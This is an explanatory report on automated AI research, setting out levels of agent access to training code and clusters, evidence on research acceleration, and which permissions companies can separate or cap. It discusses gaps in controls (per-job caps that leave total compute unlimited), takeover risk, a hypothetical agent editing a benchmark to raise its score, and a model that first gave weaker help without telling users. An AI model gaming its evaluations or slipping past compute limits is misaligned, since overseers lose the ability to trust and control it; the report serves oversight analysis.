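# Automated AI research and its need for access to compute and training code

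## What is automated AI research, and where does advice end and access begin?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI by choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hand a growing part of their research to their own systems. Much of it goes to research agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, a command line or a job scheduler. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

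AISI points out that this arrangement could reinforce itself, as a better model takes on more of the research and the research yields a better model still. If this loop ran without people, AI systems would design and train their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a July 2025 workshop for company researchers, officials and academics found disagreement over whether today's practice is the start of one. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop. Others compare AI tools to modern programming languages, which spared people from writing machine code but largely left them in charge.

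### How a company develops a model

A language model turns input text into output text using a very large set of numbers called parameters. To set them, a training program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a reward function scores each attempt, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training code is the software that controls this process: the data pipeline that selects and prepares the examples, the learning method, the reward functions and the tests.

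The work runs on clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips. A company's largest training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, so researchers test their ideas on smaller models first. Suppose a researcher suspects that removing near-duplicate web pages from the training data would make a model better at mathematics. The researcher writes a filter, trains one small model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, and compares their scores on a set of problems. If the filter helps, the researcher repeats the comparison with larger models, because a gain at small scale may disappear at a larger one. If the gain holds, the filter is added to the shared training code along with other changes, and then used in the large run. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these trials, and it is budgeted separately from the chips that train the final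 model or serve customers.

The two budgets often draw on the same machines. OpenAI once described a cluster of 7,500 servers that it used both to train large models such as GPT-3 and to run quick, small-scale research. That research included the experiments for a paper on how performance grows with model size, data and computing power. On a shared cluster, the difference between permission to start a small experiment and permission to start a very large one may be little more than a quota.

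Improving an AI model takes more than a good idea. *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI's account of its own research, describes a sequence of steps: designing an improvement, writing evaluations, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and adding the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

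### Six phases of the work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, offers a finer breakdown. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho sort more than sixty research tasks into six phases. Their model was O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task, but whose entry for computer scientists they found far too vague to track automation. The phases, each with an illustrative task, are these:

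- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. A research lead chooses whether to scale up a new recipe for the later stages of training.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications. Someone plans the data-filter comparison: which model sizes, which test problems, how many repeats.
- Build code and datasets. An engineer writes the filter itself.
- Run training and evaluation jobs, and keep the hardware and the customer-facing service working. A team watches a training run and steers it back when something goes wrong.
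- Analyse experiments, models and outside work. A researcher finds out why a model did badly on a benchmark, a standard test of ability.
- Communicate findings, feedback, status and decisions. A researcher writes a memo on what the experiment showed.

These phases take very different amounts of time. When Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers for an earlier study, their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but take up relatively little of a project. AI companies divide work partly along the same lines, though the roles overlap in practice. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power, while research engineers write the experiment code, keep runs from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

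Agents have made the most progress in engineering. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by Epoch AI's phases and found that in January 2026 most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. The amount of output is a poor measure of its value, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence and save a month of computing. But it gives a fair idea of where agents spend their effort, which is largely in the phases that consist of changing code and operating machines. The pattern may not last. Denain, Kwon and Ho note that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, which a list of human tasks would miss.

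### From pasted code to agents with access

Access was hardly an issue in the first years of chatbots. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents by hand. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their editors. Next came coding agents that could write and edit whole files. The agents of 2026 run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

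OpenAI reports that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder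 to measure.

Letting an agent run code differs from copying the same code out of a chat window because the agent has access, meaning permission to act on code, experiments or clusters without a person carrying out each step. The scale below, created for this report, divides access into five levels. The examples all use the same problem, training jobs that keep crashing after a software upgrade.

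| Level | What the AI can do | The crashing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | See only what people show it, and return only text | An engineer pastes in an error message, and the AI lists likely causes |
| Reader | Also look through code, logs and past results by itself | The AI searches the logs and reports which setting it suspects |
| Proposer | Write complete code changes or experiment plans, which people then run or merge | The AI writes the correction, and an engineer merges it, that is, adds it to the shared code |
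| Bounded experimenter | Run its own experiments inside a fixed environment with a set compute budget | The AI reproduces the crash in an isolated copy of the system and tries settings until the jobs run |
| Full-access agent | Change shared training code and launch jobs on a shared cluster | The AI tests settings on the live cluster, corrects the shared code and restarts the jobs |

A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally take two to three days. An agent that tests settings on live jobs is near the top of the scale, regardless of who merges the fix.

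Anthropic also uses Claude at lower levels of access. Claude acts as a reader when new data scientists there have it read the codebase and explain which data sources feed which dashboards, an example that Toner and colleagues quote. It acts as a bounded experimenter in a standard test that the company runs with each new model, in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible. People set the goal and the correctness checks beforehand, and Claude then rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

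An AI's permissions are separate from its ability. Epoch AI also rates each of its tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. An AI could earn a 4 for analysing results, doing most of the job from a single broad request, with read-only permissions. A clumsy agent with unrestricted access to a cluster would earn a 1 and could still do a great deal of damage. The five levels of access also don't correspond to the five levels of self-improving AI that a group of Chinese researchers proposed in September 2026, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes.

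Advisers and readers only give advice. A reader may learn far more about a company's work than an adviser does, but nothing in the company's systems changes until a person acts on what it reports. Bounded experimenters and full-access agents execute code and use computing power without a person reviewing each step first. They also get execution feedback, which means they can test an idea and use the result in their next attempt. These two kinds of system differ in how far the effects of their actions can spread. A bounded experimenter's mistakes should stay inside its environment, as long as the restrictions on that environment work.

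The proposer is the disputed case. It can reasonably be called advisory, because its code takes effect only when a person runs or merges it. But the code is then used exactly as the AI wrote it, and an engineer who approves five hundred lines without understanding them has contributed little beyond permission. Whether a proposer is only advising therefore depends largely on the review. At Anthropic, engineers direct and review Claude's code, and an automated reviewer, also Claude, checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the merge. The more the engineers rely on that reviewer, the less a proposer differs from an agent that changes the code itself.

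### The argument

One common proposal for keeping powerful AI safe is to let it advise and leave every consequential act to people. An argument about catastrophic risk holds that AI companies will not be able to do this where they most want to use AI. It has three premises:

1. AI research is the most valuable use of AI.
2. Most of its value needs access: the AI has to run experiments, change training code and use large clusters.
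3. That access is critical authority, meaning power to act whose misuse could cause harm that people could not afterwards undo.

Therefore no company can have the most valuable use of AI without handing over critical authority.

"Valuable" here means valuable to the companies that decide what their models and chips will do, compared with other uses such as selling the models to customers. The second premise is about how much of the benefit depends on access. Hardly anyone would deny that an AI with access gets more done than one without it, but an AI that could only advise could still provide a tenth of the benefit or nine tenths. That share depends partly on research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing. Advice from an AI with excellent taste might be worth a lot even if people had to run every experiment themselves.

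The third premise is about what the permissions make possible, so it can be true of an AI that has never misused them. It also has to be about the same access as the second premise. If a bounded experimenter could deliver most of the value, and only a full-access agent could do irreversible harm, the two premises would be true of different kinds of access and the conclusion would not follow.

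## Why do AI companies value it above other uses of AI?

The case for AI research as the most valuable use of AI depends mostly on its potential to improve the AI itself. A company that sells its model to a law firm earns a fee, but the model stays the same. If the company instead uses the model to work on training methods, it may get a better model, which it can then use for the same work.

### The compounding argument

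If research agents find a way to reach a given level of ability with half the computing power, the company can train a more capable model on the chips it already has. Some discoveries of this kind also reduce the computing power needed to run a finished model, so the company can run more copies at once. Either way, the company gains research labour without hiring anyone, and it can use that labour to look for the next discovery.

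Small versions of this have already happened. METR lists two in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note with data up to August 2026. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving algorithms, had found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, the basic arithmetic of training. This made the operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main model, by 1%. OpenAI later had its model GPT-5.6 Sol launch and monitor the training of a small helper model that guesses a larger model's next words. The resulting improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

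A saving of 1% doesn't set off an explosion. Whether the loop gathers speed depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Say the first doubling of training efficiency takes six months, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research that the company's AI can do in a month. Later doublings would then take this long:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the previous one | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
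|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.5 months |
| Twice as much | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 times as much | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months | 20.3 months |

In the top row, the second doubling needs 1.5 times the research but the AI works twice as fast, so it takes 6 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 4.5 months. Researchers call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion if it happens without new chips. In the bottom row, progress slows down because the problems get harder faster than the AI gets better at them. The table leaves out the computing power that experiments use, and a shortage of it could hold research back however much labour a company has.

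Revenue from customers also funds research by paying for chips and staff, but more slowly, because someone has to build the data centre first. A rival with the same revenue can also buy the same chips. A company can use a new training method in its next run, and rivals have to discover the method themselves as long as it stays secret.

### How much better methods are worth

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data rather than more computing power, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The loop would matter little if models improved mainly because companies bought more chips. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders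 have typically overestimated the number. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so companies still need chips to find better methods.

Estimates of the rate vary, but all are large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 36,000 chips to train in a given time would need 6,000 a year later and 1,000 the year after. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the gain at about fourfold a year for a single company, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. His figure describes research driven by people, so it is a useful baseline for what automation could add.

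Most of these gains are small and come from many places, such as changes to a model's design, cleaner training data and faster software. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for such gains and 200 explore new approaches. Both groups spend much of their time writing software and running experiments, so AI could multiply their efforts. If ten times as many researchers found ten times as many gains, the fourfold yearly improvement would become fortyfold. The essay treats that as unlikely. People may already be finding most of the gains worth having, in which case automation might double the yearly rate, or raise it by only a fifth, to 4.8-fold. At worst, the agents would just find sooner the gains that people would have found anyway.

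Past efficiency gains are also an imperfect guide to what the loop could do, because some methods work well only at large scale. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, in which each input passes through only part of the model, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Somebody who measured the gain only at the larger scale would credit all of it to the design itself, although most of it came from the growth in computing power. A company that automated its research but bought no more chips could not expect another gain of that size.

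Davidson thinks this weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, but only slightly. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time, so scale can explain only a little of each measured gain. This is a guess about how companies keep their records, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would confirm or refute it.

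### The race between companies

Compounding also makes a lead more valuable. In the top row of the table, a company six months ahead of its rival has a twofold advantage in efficiency when it completes its first doubling. By its fourth doubling, the same six-month lead gives it about a fourfold advantage. A company that believes it is in the top row therefore has a strong reason to automate early and to fear that a rival will do so first.

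What AI companies pay researchers gives some idea of how much they value research labour. According to Hyperdimensional, they routinely offer top researchers packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If an AI system could do even part of the same work, companies could run thousands of copies of it day and night.

They also guard what they learn. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026. He said the decision "took some consideration" because it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both Pachocki's explanation and a METR employee's view that gains in computing efficiency are a very large component of the acceleration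 in AI research. A curve of pretraining loss over time gives rivals a hint of how large those gains have been.

Anthropic has even withheld some of this work from customers. Its documentation for Claude Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less effective at building frontier language models, for example at designing pretraining pipelines or the infrastructure for large training runs. At first the model gave weaker help without telling the user, but Anthropic later made the restriction explicit. Anthropic itself uses Claude for this kind of research every day. It may have imposed the restriction as much for safety as for competitive reasons, but the decision suggests that it does not treat AI research as just another service to sell.

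OpenAI has set dates for automating its research. In March 2026, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quoted Pachocki as expecting, by September, research interns "that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers". OpenAI declared that goal met on time, and its next target is a fully automated researcher. It reached the intern goal quickly, given that its best model at the time of Pachocki's forecast could solve only 8% of the tasks in a test built from problems that had delayed the company's own research and engineering. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, estimated at that time a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026.

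### How large the benefit has been

A system can do an intern's tasks without making the company's models improve any faster. The most direct evidence of this comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research from end to end due to AI, although AI was automating some components of the research with people still involved.

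This was despite heavy use of AI. AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, yet around 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

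A capability index is a sensible measure because it reflects what the research achieved, not how much code it took, but it reacts slowly. Much of the shift to AI-written code came in the six months before Argon's release, and large training runs take a long time, so some of the effect may not have reached the index by October.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, sounded much more positive a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. But he was describing something more limited than the term usually means. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Hamza Faisal describes AI systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find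 bugs, and notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own.

The interview and the safety report conflict less than they appear to. Four releases in five weeks may show that a company has become quicker at turning research into products, rather than at making discoveries. AI could also be a major factor in progress that is not accelerating. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need increasing help from AI just to keep up its old pace, as in the middle row of the table. Still, a chief executive's interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and neither the remarks nor the releases show how much faster research has become.

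Public records are no more encouraging. METR collected seven series that track the efficiency of algorithms over many years and found no clear change in slope around January 2026. The series most like a company's own work is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time fell by a factor of about 700. Contributors credited AI in five cases, which together account for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system built by the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not outstanding compared with past improvements in the contest. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and none of those gains is credited to AI.

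METR's method can detect an acceleration where there is one. The makers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in less than six months of 2026. Discovery in mathematics also sped up, although METR found this harder to measure. So AI can speed up discovery a great deal in some fields, but there is no visible change in algorithmic efficiency. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", partly because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a simple model advanced the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

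*How much has discovery accelerated?* offers several possible explanations. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to find better algorithms, AI may be worse at finding algorithms, or companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. Secrecy is plausible because a private training method is valuable in a race between companies, and outside testers have little means of checking. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, based their assessment of research abilities on public models. But secrecy cannot explain Google's finding, because Google was looking at its own research.

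A faster trend would not prove much by itself either. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. At that time, AI still contributed to research mostly through short pieces of code that people copied from chatbots. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Anyone who finds an acceleration in 2027 will have to separate the effect of research agents from the effects of new methods and larger clusters.

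### Does the premise hold?

Critics fairly point out that customers already pay large sums for AI, while the return on automated research is mostly a forecast. No leading company has stopped serving customers to give their chips to research agents, partly because the two uses support each other. Revenue from customers buys the chips for research, which produces the models that customers will pay for next year, so it is hard to say which use is worth more overall. In practice, companies have to decide how to use their next batch of chips, and outsiders know little about how they do so. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, but outsiders can't tell from that total how much will go to research.

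In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. Their example is a made-up company that devotes 64% of its computing power to making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Real figures would show much better than executives' statements whether companies value automated AI research above other uses, although they would combine it with capabilities research done by people.

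Another objection is that what benefits one company may not benefit society. Automated research is valuable to a company partly because it can put the company ahead of its rivals. If every company automates to the same degree, they all take on the risks without gaining an advantage over each other. This is why Larsen and Dean also want companies to shift computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

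The companies seem to recognise the problem. Pachocki has proposed that they adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. These statements are consistent with companies valuing automated AI research above other uses of AI. But they suggest that what each company wants depends on what its rivals do, and that each would lose less from a limit that applied to all of them than from one it adopted alone.

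The doubt about whether the benefit is real is harder to answer. Supporters of the premise can reply that compounding gains look small at first, and that by the time a company has proof, a rival may already be far ahead. This reasoning explains why companies invest so heavily before the results are in. It would also explain their investment if they were wrong, since a company in the bottom row of the table could hold the same belief for years before the slowdown became obvious.

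The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise, that companies expect automated research to become their most valuable use of AI and that no company wants to be the only one to give it up. This premise is enough for the argument about access, because expectations are enough to make a company grant permissions. But expectations don't show how much a company would lose by refusing. If Google's finding still holds and is typical of the industry, companies whose AI could only advise would so far have lost a good deal of convenience but little measurable progress. The loss would grow steeply if the loop began to accelerate, which is also when a mistake by an AI with access to training code could do the most damage.

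## What access does each stage of a research project need?

A research project needs different permissions at different stages, and a company can grant an AI agent some of them and withhold the rest. For example, one agent might be able to read every log but not start a job, while another might have a small allowance of chips but be unable to change code that other teams use. The project described below, including its numbers, is invented, but it follows a realistic path from an idea about reinforcement learning to a large training run.

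### From idea to adoption

The company in this example trains its model on mathematics problems after pretraining. The model attempts each problem eight times. The training code compares each attempt's score with the average, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem and the company has wasted the computing power.

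If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n attempts all succeed or all fail is p^n + (1 − p)^n. With eight attempts, that is less than 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, but about 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. The waste on such problems therefore grows as the model gets better at them. A researcher suggests making four attempts at first and continuing only with the problems that gave mixed results.

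The researcher gives the idea to an agent, which first searches the training code and the logs of earlier runs. It finds that the model learned nothing from 60% of the problems in the last week of the previous large run. An adviser working from published papers could have suggested the same method, but it would not have known whether this company's training had this flaw. The agent also finds that another team tried something similar a year earlier and gave up because of an unrelated bug.

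Next, the agent writes the change in a branch, which is a separate copy of the code where edits affect nobody else. To check that the new code works, it trains a small model on 16 chips for six hours, which uses 96 chip-hours. The first job crashes within minutes, but the second finishes after the agent corrects a mistake.

A job that finishes doesn't show that the method is better. The researcher gives the agent a budget of 4,000 chip-hours, enough for about forty small runs, and the agent decides how to use it. It tries different numbers of first attempts, repeats each setting with different random starting points, and stops runs that are clearly doing badly. The metrics show that the model is improving on easy problems but not on hard ones, and the method is causing this. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, its first four attempts will all fail 81% of the time, and the new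 code then drops the problem, even though the company most wants the model to learn hard problems. The agent changes the code to keep some of the problems that failed four times, and scores on hard problems recover.

The next trial uses a larger model on 256 chips of the shared cluster for three days. At 2 a.m. on the second night, a chip fails and the run stops. Someone has to find the faulty machine, exclude it and restart the run from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. If nobody does this until an engineer arrives at 9 a.m., 256 chips sit idle for seven hours. That wastes nearly 1,800 chip-hours, equal to almost half the budget for all the small runs.

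The gain holds at the larger scale, so an engineer merges the change into the shared training code, where it affects every team that trains a model. Some weeks later, a research lead starts the large run, which uses 8,000 chips for 30 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours. That is the same amount of compute as 60,000 of the small tests.

The table gives the lowest level of access at which an AI could complete each stage itself, and the work a person would have to do if the AI had less access.

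| Stage | Permission | Lowest level of access | What a person must do if the company withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the problem | Read past results and code | Reader | Search the logs and paste the relevant parts into a chat |
| Write the change | Write to a separate copy of the code | Proposer | Put the AI's suggested code into the right files |
| Check that it runs | Launch small jobs | Bounded experimenter | Start each job and report the errors back |
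| Compare versions | Spend a compute budget | Bounded experimenter | Approve and submit each batch of runs |
| Judge the results | Read metrics | Reader | Export the scores and charts for the AI |
| Keep the larger trial going | Restart failed runs | Full-access agent on a shared cluster, bounded experimenter in an isolated one | Stay on call, change the settings and restart the run |
| Adopt the change | Merge into shared training code | Full-access agent | Review the change and merge it |
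| Use it in a new model | Start a large run | Full-access agent | Approve the plan and launch the run |

The last two permissions have the widest effects, but the project uses them least. If people keep only those two, they have to step in twice. If they also keep the right to launch small jobs, they have to step in about forty more times, or at least once for each batch, and the agent waits each time. A real project would probably merge its change in several pieces, which would narrow the gap. Even so, keeping people in charge of only the decisions with the widest effects interrupts the project far less often than having a person start every job.

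### Permissions that come apart

A researcher may start a small job and a very large one with the same command, but the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, can treat them differently. It can reject jobs above a certain size, cap each user's hours or give some users lower priority.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training open models, let AI agents use its own cluster but gave people priority. The agents' jobs could use only idle machines, and the scheduler cancelled a job whenever a person wanted the machine. In *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) described how two agents competed under these rules in a version of the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants may change only the optimiser, the part of the training code that works out how to adjust the parameters, and the winner reaches a set loss in the fewest training steps. One agent was OpenAI's Codex with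 GPT-5.5, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Each repeatedly wrote a variant, submitted it to the scheduler, read the training log and kept the best result, and together they made about 10,000 runs. Claude reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

These agents could launch thousands of low-priority jobs on a shared cluster without taking chips from colleagues, but low priority doesn't limit the total compute they use. During one stretch of the experiment, Codex ran many jobs in parallel and completed about 24 hours of training for every hour it was active. A cap on the size of each job doesn't limit the total either. In the invented project, a limit of 16 chips per job would stop the agent from starting the large run, but the agent could still use as much compute in 60,000 small jobs. To limit an agent's overall use, a company therefore also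 has to cap the total compute across all its jobs.

Even with permission to run jobs, the agents still depended on a person. Claude stopped every nine or ten hours because it had concluded that it could not beat the record, and Bakouch had to tell it to continue. As a result, it was idle about a third of the time.

A company can also vary what an agent may read without changing what it may run. Prime Intellect is building a benchmark with three versions. In the first, the agent has only the model's own knowledge. In the second, it can search research papers, and in the third it can also use the web and look up the current human records. In an early trial, Claude found a paper that no other model had found, and the paper led to the best result. This is a single case from a conference talk, but it suggests that some of the apparent benefit of running experiments may come from reading.

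Access to the shared code and access to a private copy of it are the easiest to separate, because software companies already separate them for their own staff. An engineer can change anything in a branch but usually needs a colleague's approval to merge it. The same rule works for an agent as long as the colleague has time to read the change, but finding that time is getting harder. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read them.

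Anthropic's automated reviewer does some of that reading. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer can catch some that people don't. But it would have missed the other two thirds, which is a reason to keep a person involved in changes to training code.

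Permission to test a repair can also be separate from permission to deploy it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may have taken only a minute to decide. The engineer's approval step gives more protection if the engineer looked at something other than Claude's own tests.

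For the same reason, permission to change a training method should be separate from permission to change the tests used to evaluate it. The speedrun uses fixed data and requires new records to meet a statistical threshold, so a lucky run doesn't count. In the invented project, an agent that could edit the mathematics benchmark as well as the training code could raise the score without improving the model. The company can prevent this by storing the benchmark where the agent can run it but not edit it.

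### Permissions that come together

The work of repairing a run that is already under way is much harder to divide up. Someone who sees the logs but not the settings can only guess at the cause of a crash, and even with both, they can't test the guess unless they can restart the run. To be useful, these permissions have to be granted together, and on a shared cluster that is close to full access.

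For example, when tens of thousands of training jobs crashed at Anthropic, Claude found a fix on the live cluster. It needed read access to see which jobs were failing and how, and permission to change environment settings, which are values that a program picks up from the system around it, usually when it starts. Testing a setting normally requires changing its value, restarting the job and waiting to see whether it crashes. Claude repeated this cycle until it found the debugging flag responsible, and then it reproduced the crash reliably.

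If Claude could only read, an engineer would have had to run each of those tests and report the result. Anthropic compares Claude's two hours with an estimate of two to three days for the work as people usually do it. The comparison leaves out the case in which Claude chooses each setting to test and an engineer enters it. The incident therefore shows that an agent with access can be very fast, but not how much of the speed came from the access and how much from Claude's skill at diagnosis. Anthropic also picked the incident to illustrate success on its most open-ended tasks, so a typical case may have gone less well.

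Claude might not have needed the live cluster for all of this. Once it could reproduce the crash at will, a copy of one failing job in an isolated environment might have been enough to find the flag. But an engineer with tens of thousands of jobs down has little time to build a copy, so the company would probably need to have prepared one in advance. A small copy would also miss faults that appear only at full scale, such as those that occur when thousands of chips exchange data at the same moment.

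An agent that may restart a large run with different settings can in effect launch a new large run on chips that someone else has already reserved. A company can prevent this by allowing restarts only with the same code and settings. Under that rule, the agent could still deal with the failed chip in the invented project, since that run only had to resume on other machines. It could not have fixed Anthropic's crashes, which came from a setting.

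A company could also let an agent that watches a run pause it but not change it. A mistaken pause wastes chip time but leaves the checkpoint and the code unchanged. The company can also limit access to the length of an incident, so that the agent loses the right to alter live jobs when the engineer closes the case. Neither measure separates the permissions during the repair itself, when the agent needs them all.

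### What companies grant

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI says, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day to run agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts every member of the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

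Use had grown a great deal by October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the spending figures for that month, and The Rundown AI gives the running time.

| Measure of agent use at OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour | 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher |
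| Daily inference, median researcher | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily inference, 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |

Part of the rise in spending may be due to a switch to more expensive models rather than more work. EconoTimes reports that the median rose by 62% between September and October alone, and that OpenAI gives the switch as one possible reason. The running-time figures don't depend on model prices, although they don't measure the quality of the work.

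These figures show how much work OpenAI delegates, but they are only indirect evidence of what it permits its agents to do. An agent adds the same running time whether it spends eight hours writing code in a branch or restarting live runs. Inference spending also excludes the chips that run the experiments.

OpenAI's usage figures make it unlikely that people approve each step their agents take. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average. According to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, users at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. Over an eight-hour day, that is more than seven and a half hours of agent work for each hour a person has to review it. These users have to let their agents take most steps unsupervised, at least within some limits.

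The kind of work agents do is a better clue to the permissions they need. OpenAI found growth in run monitoring and technical help between January and August, and these are the stages where permissions are hardest to separate. An agent that monitors a live run needs at least its logs, and one that troubleshoots infrastructure often needs to change something to test whether it caused the problem. OpenAI's staff say that agents are especially good at this kind of troubleshooting. Several teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support have also become less frequent, and they don't appear to have moved to another channel run by people.

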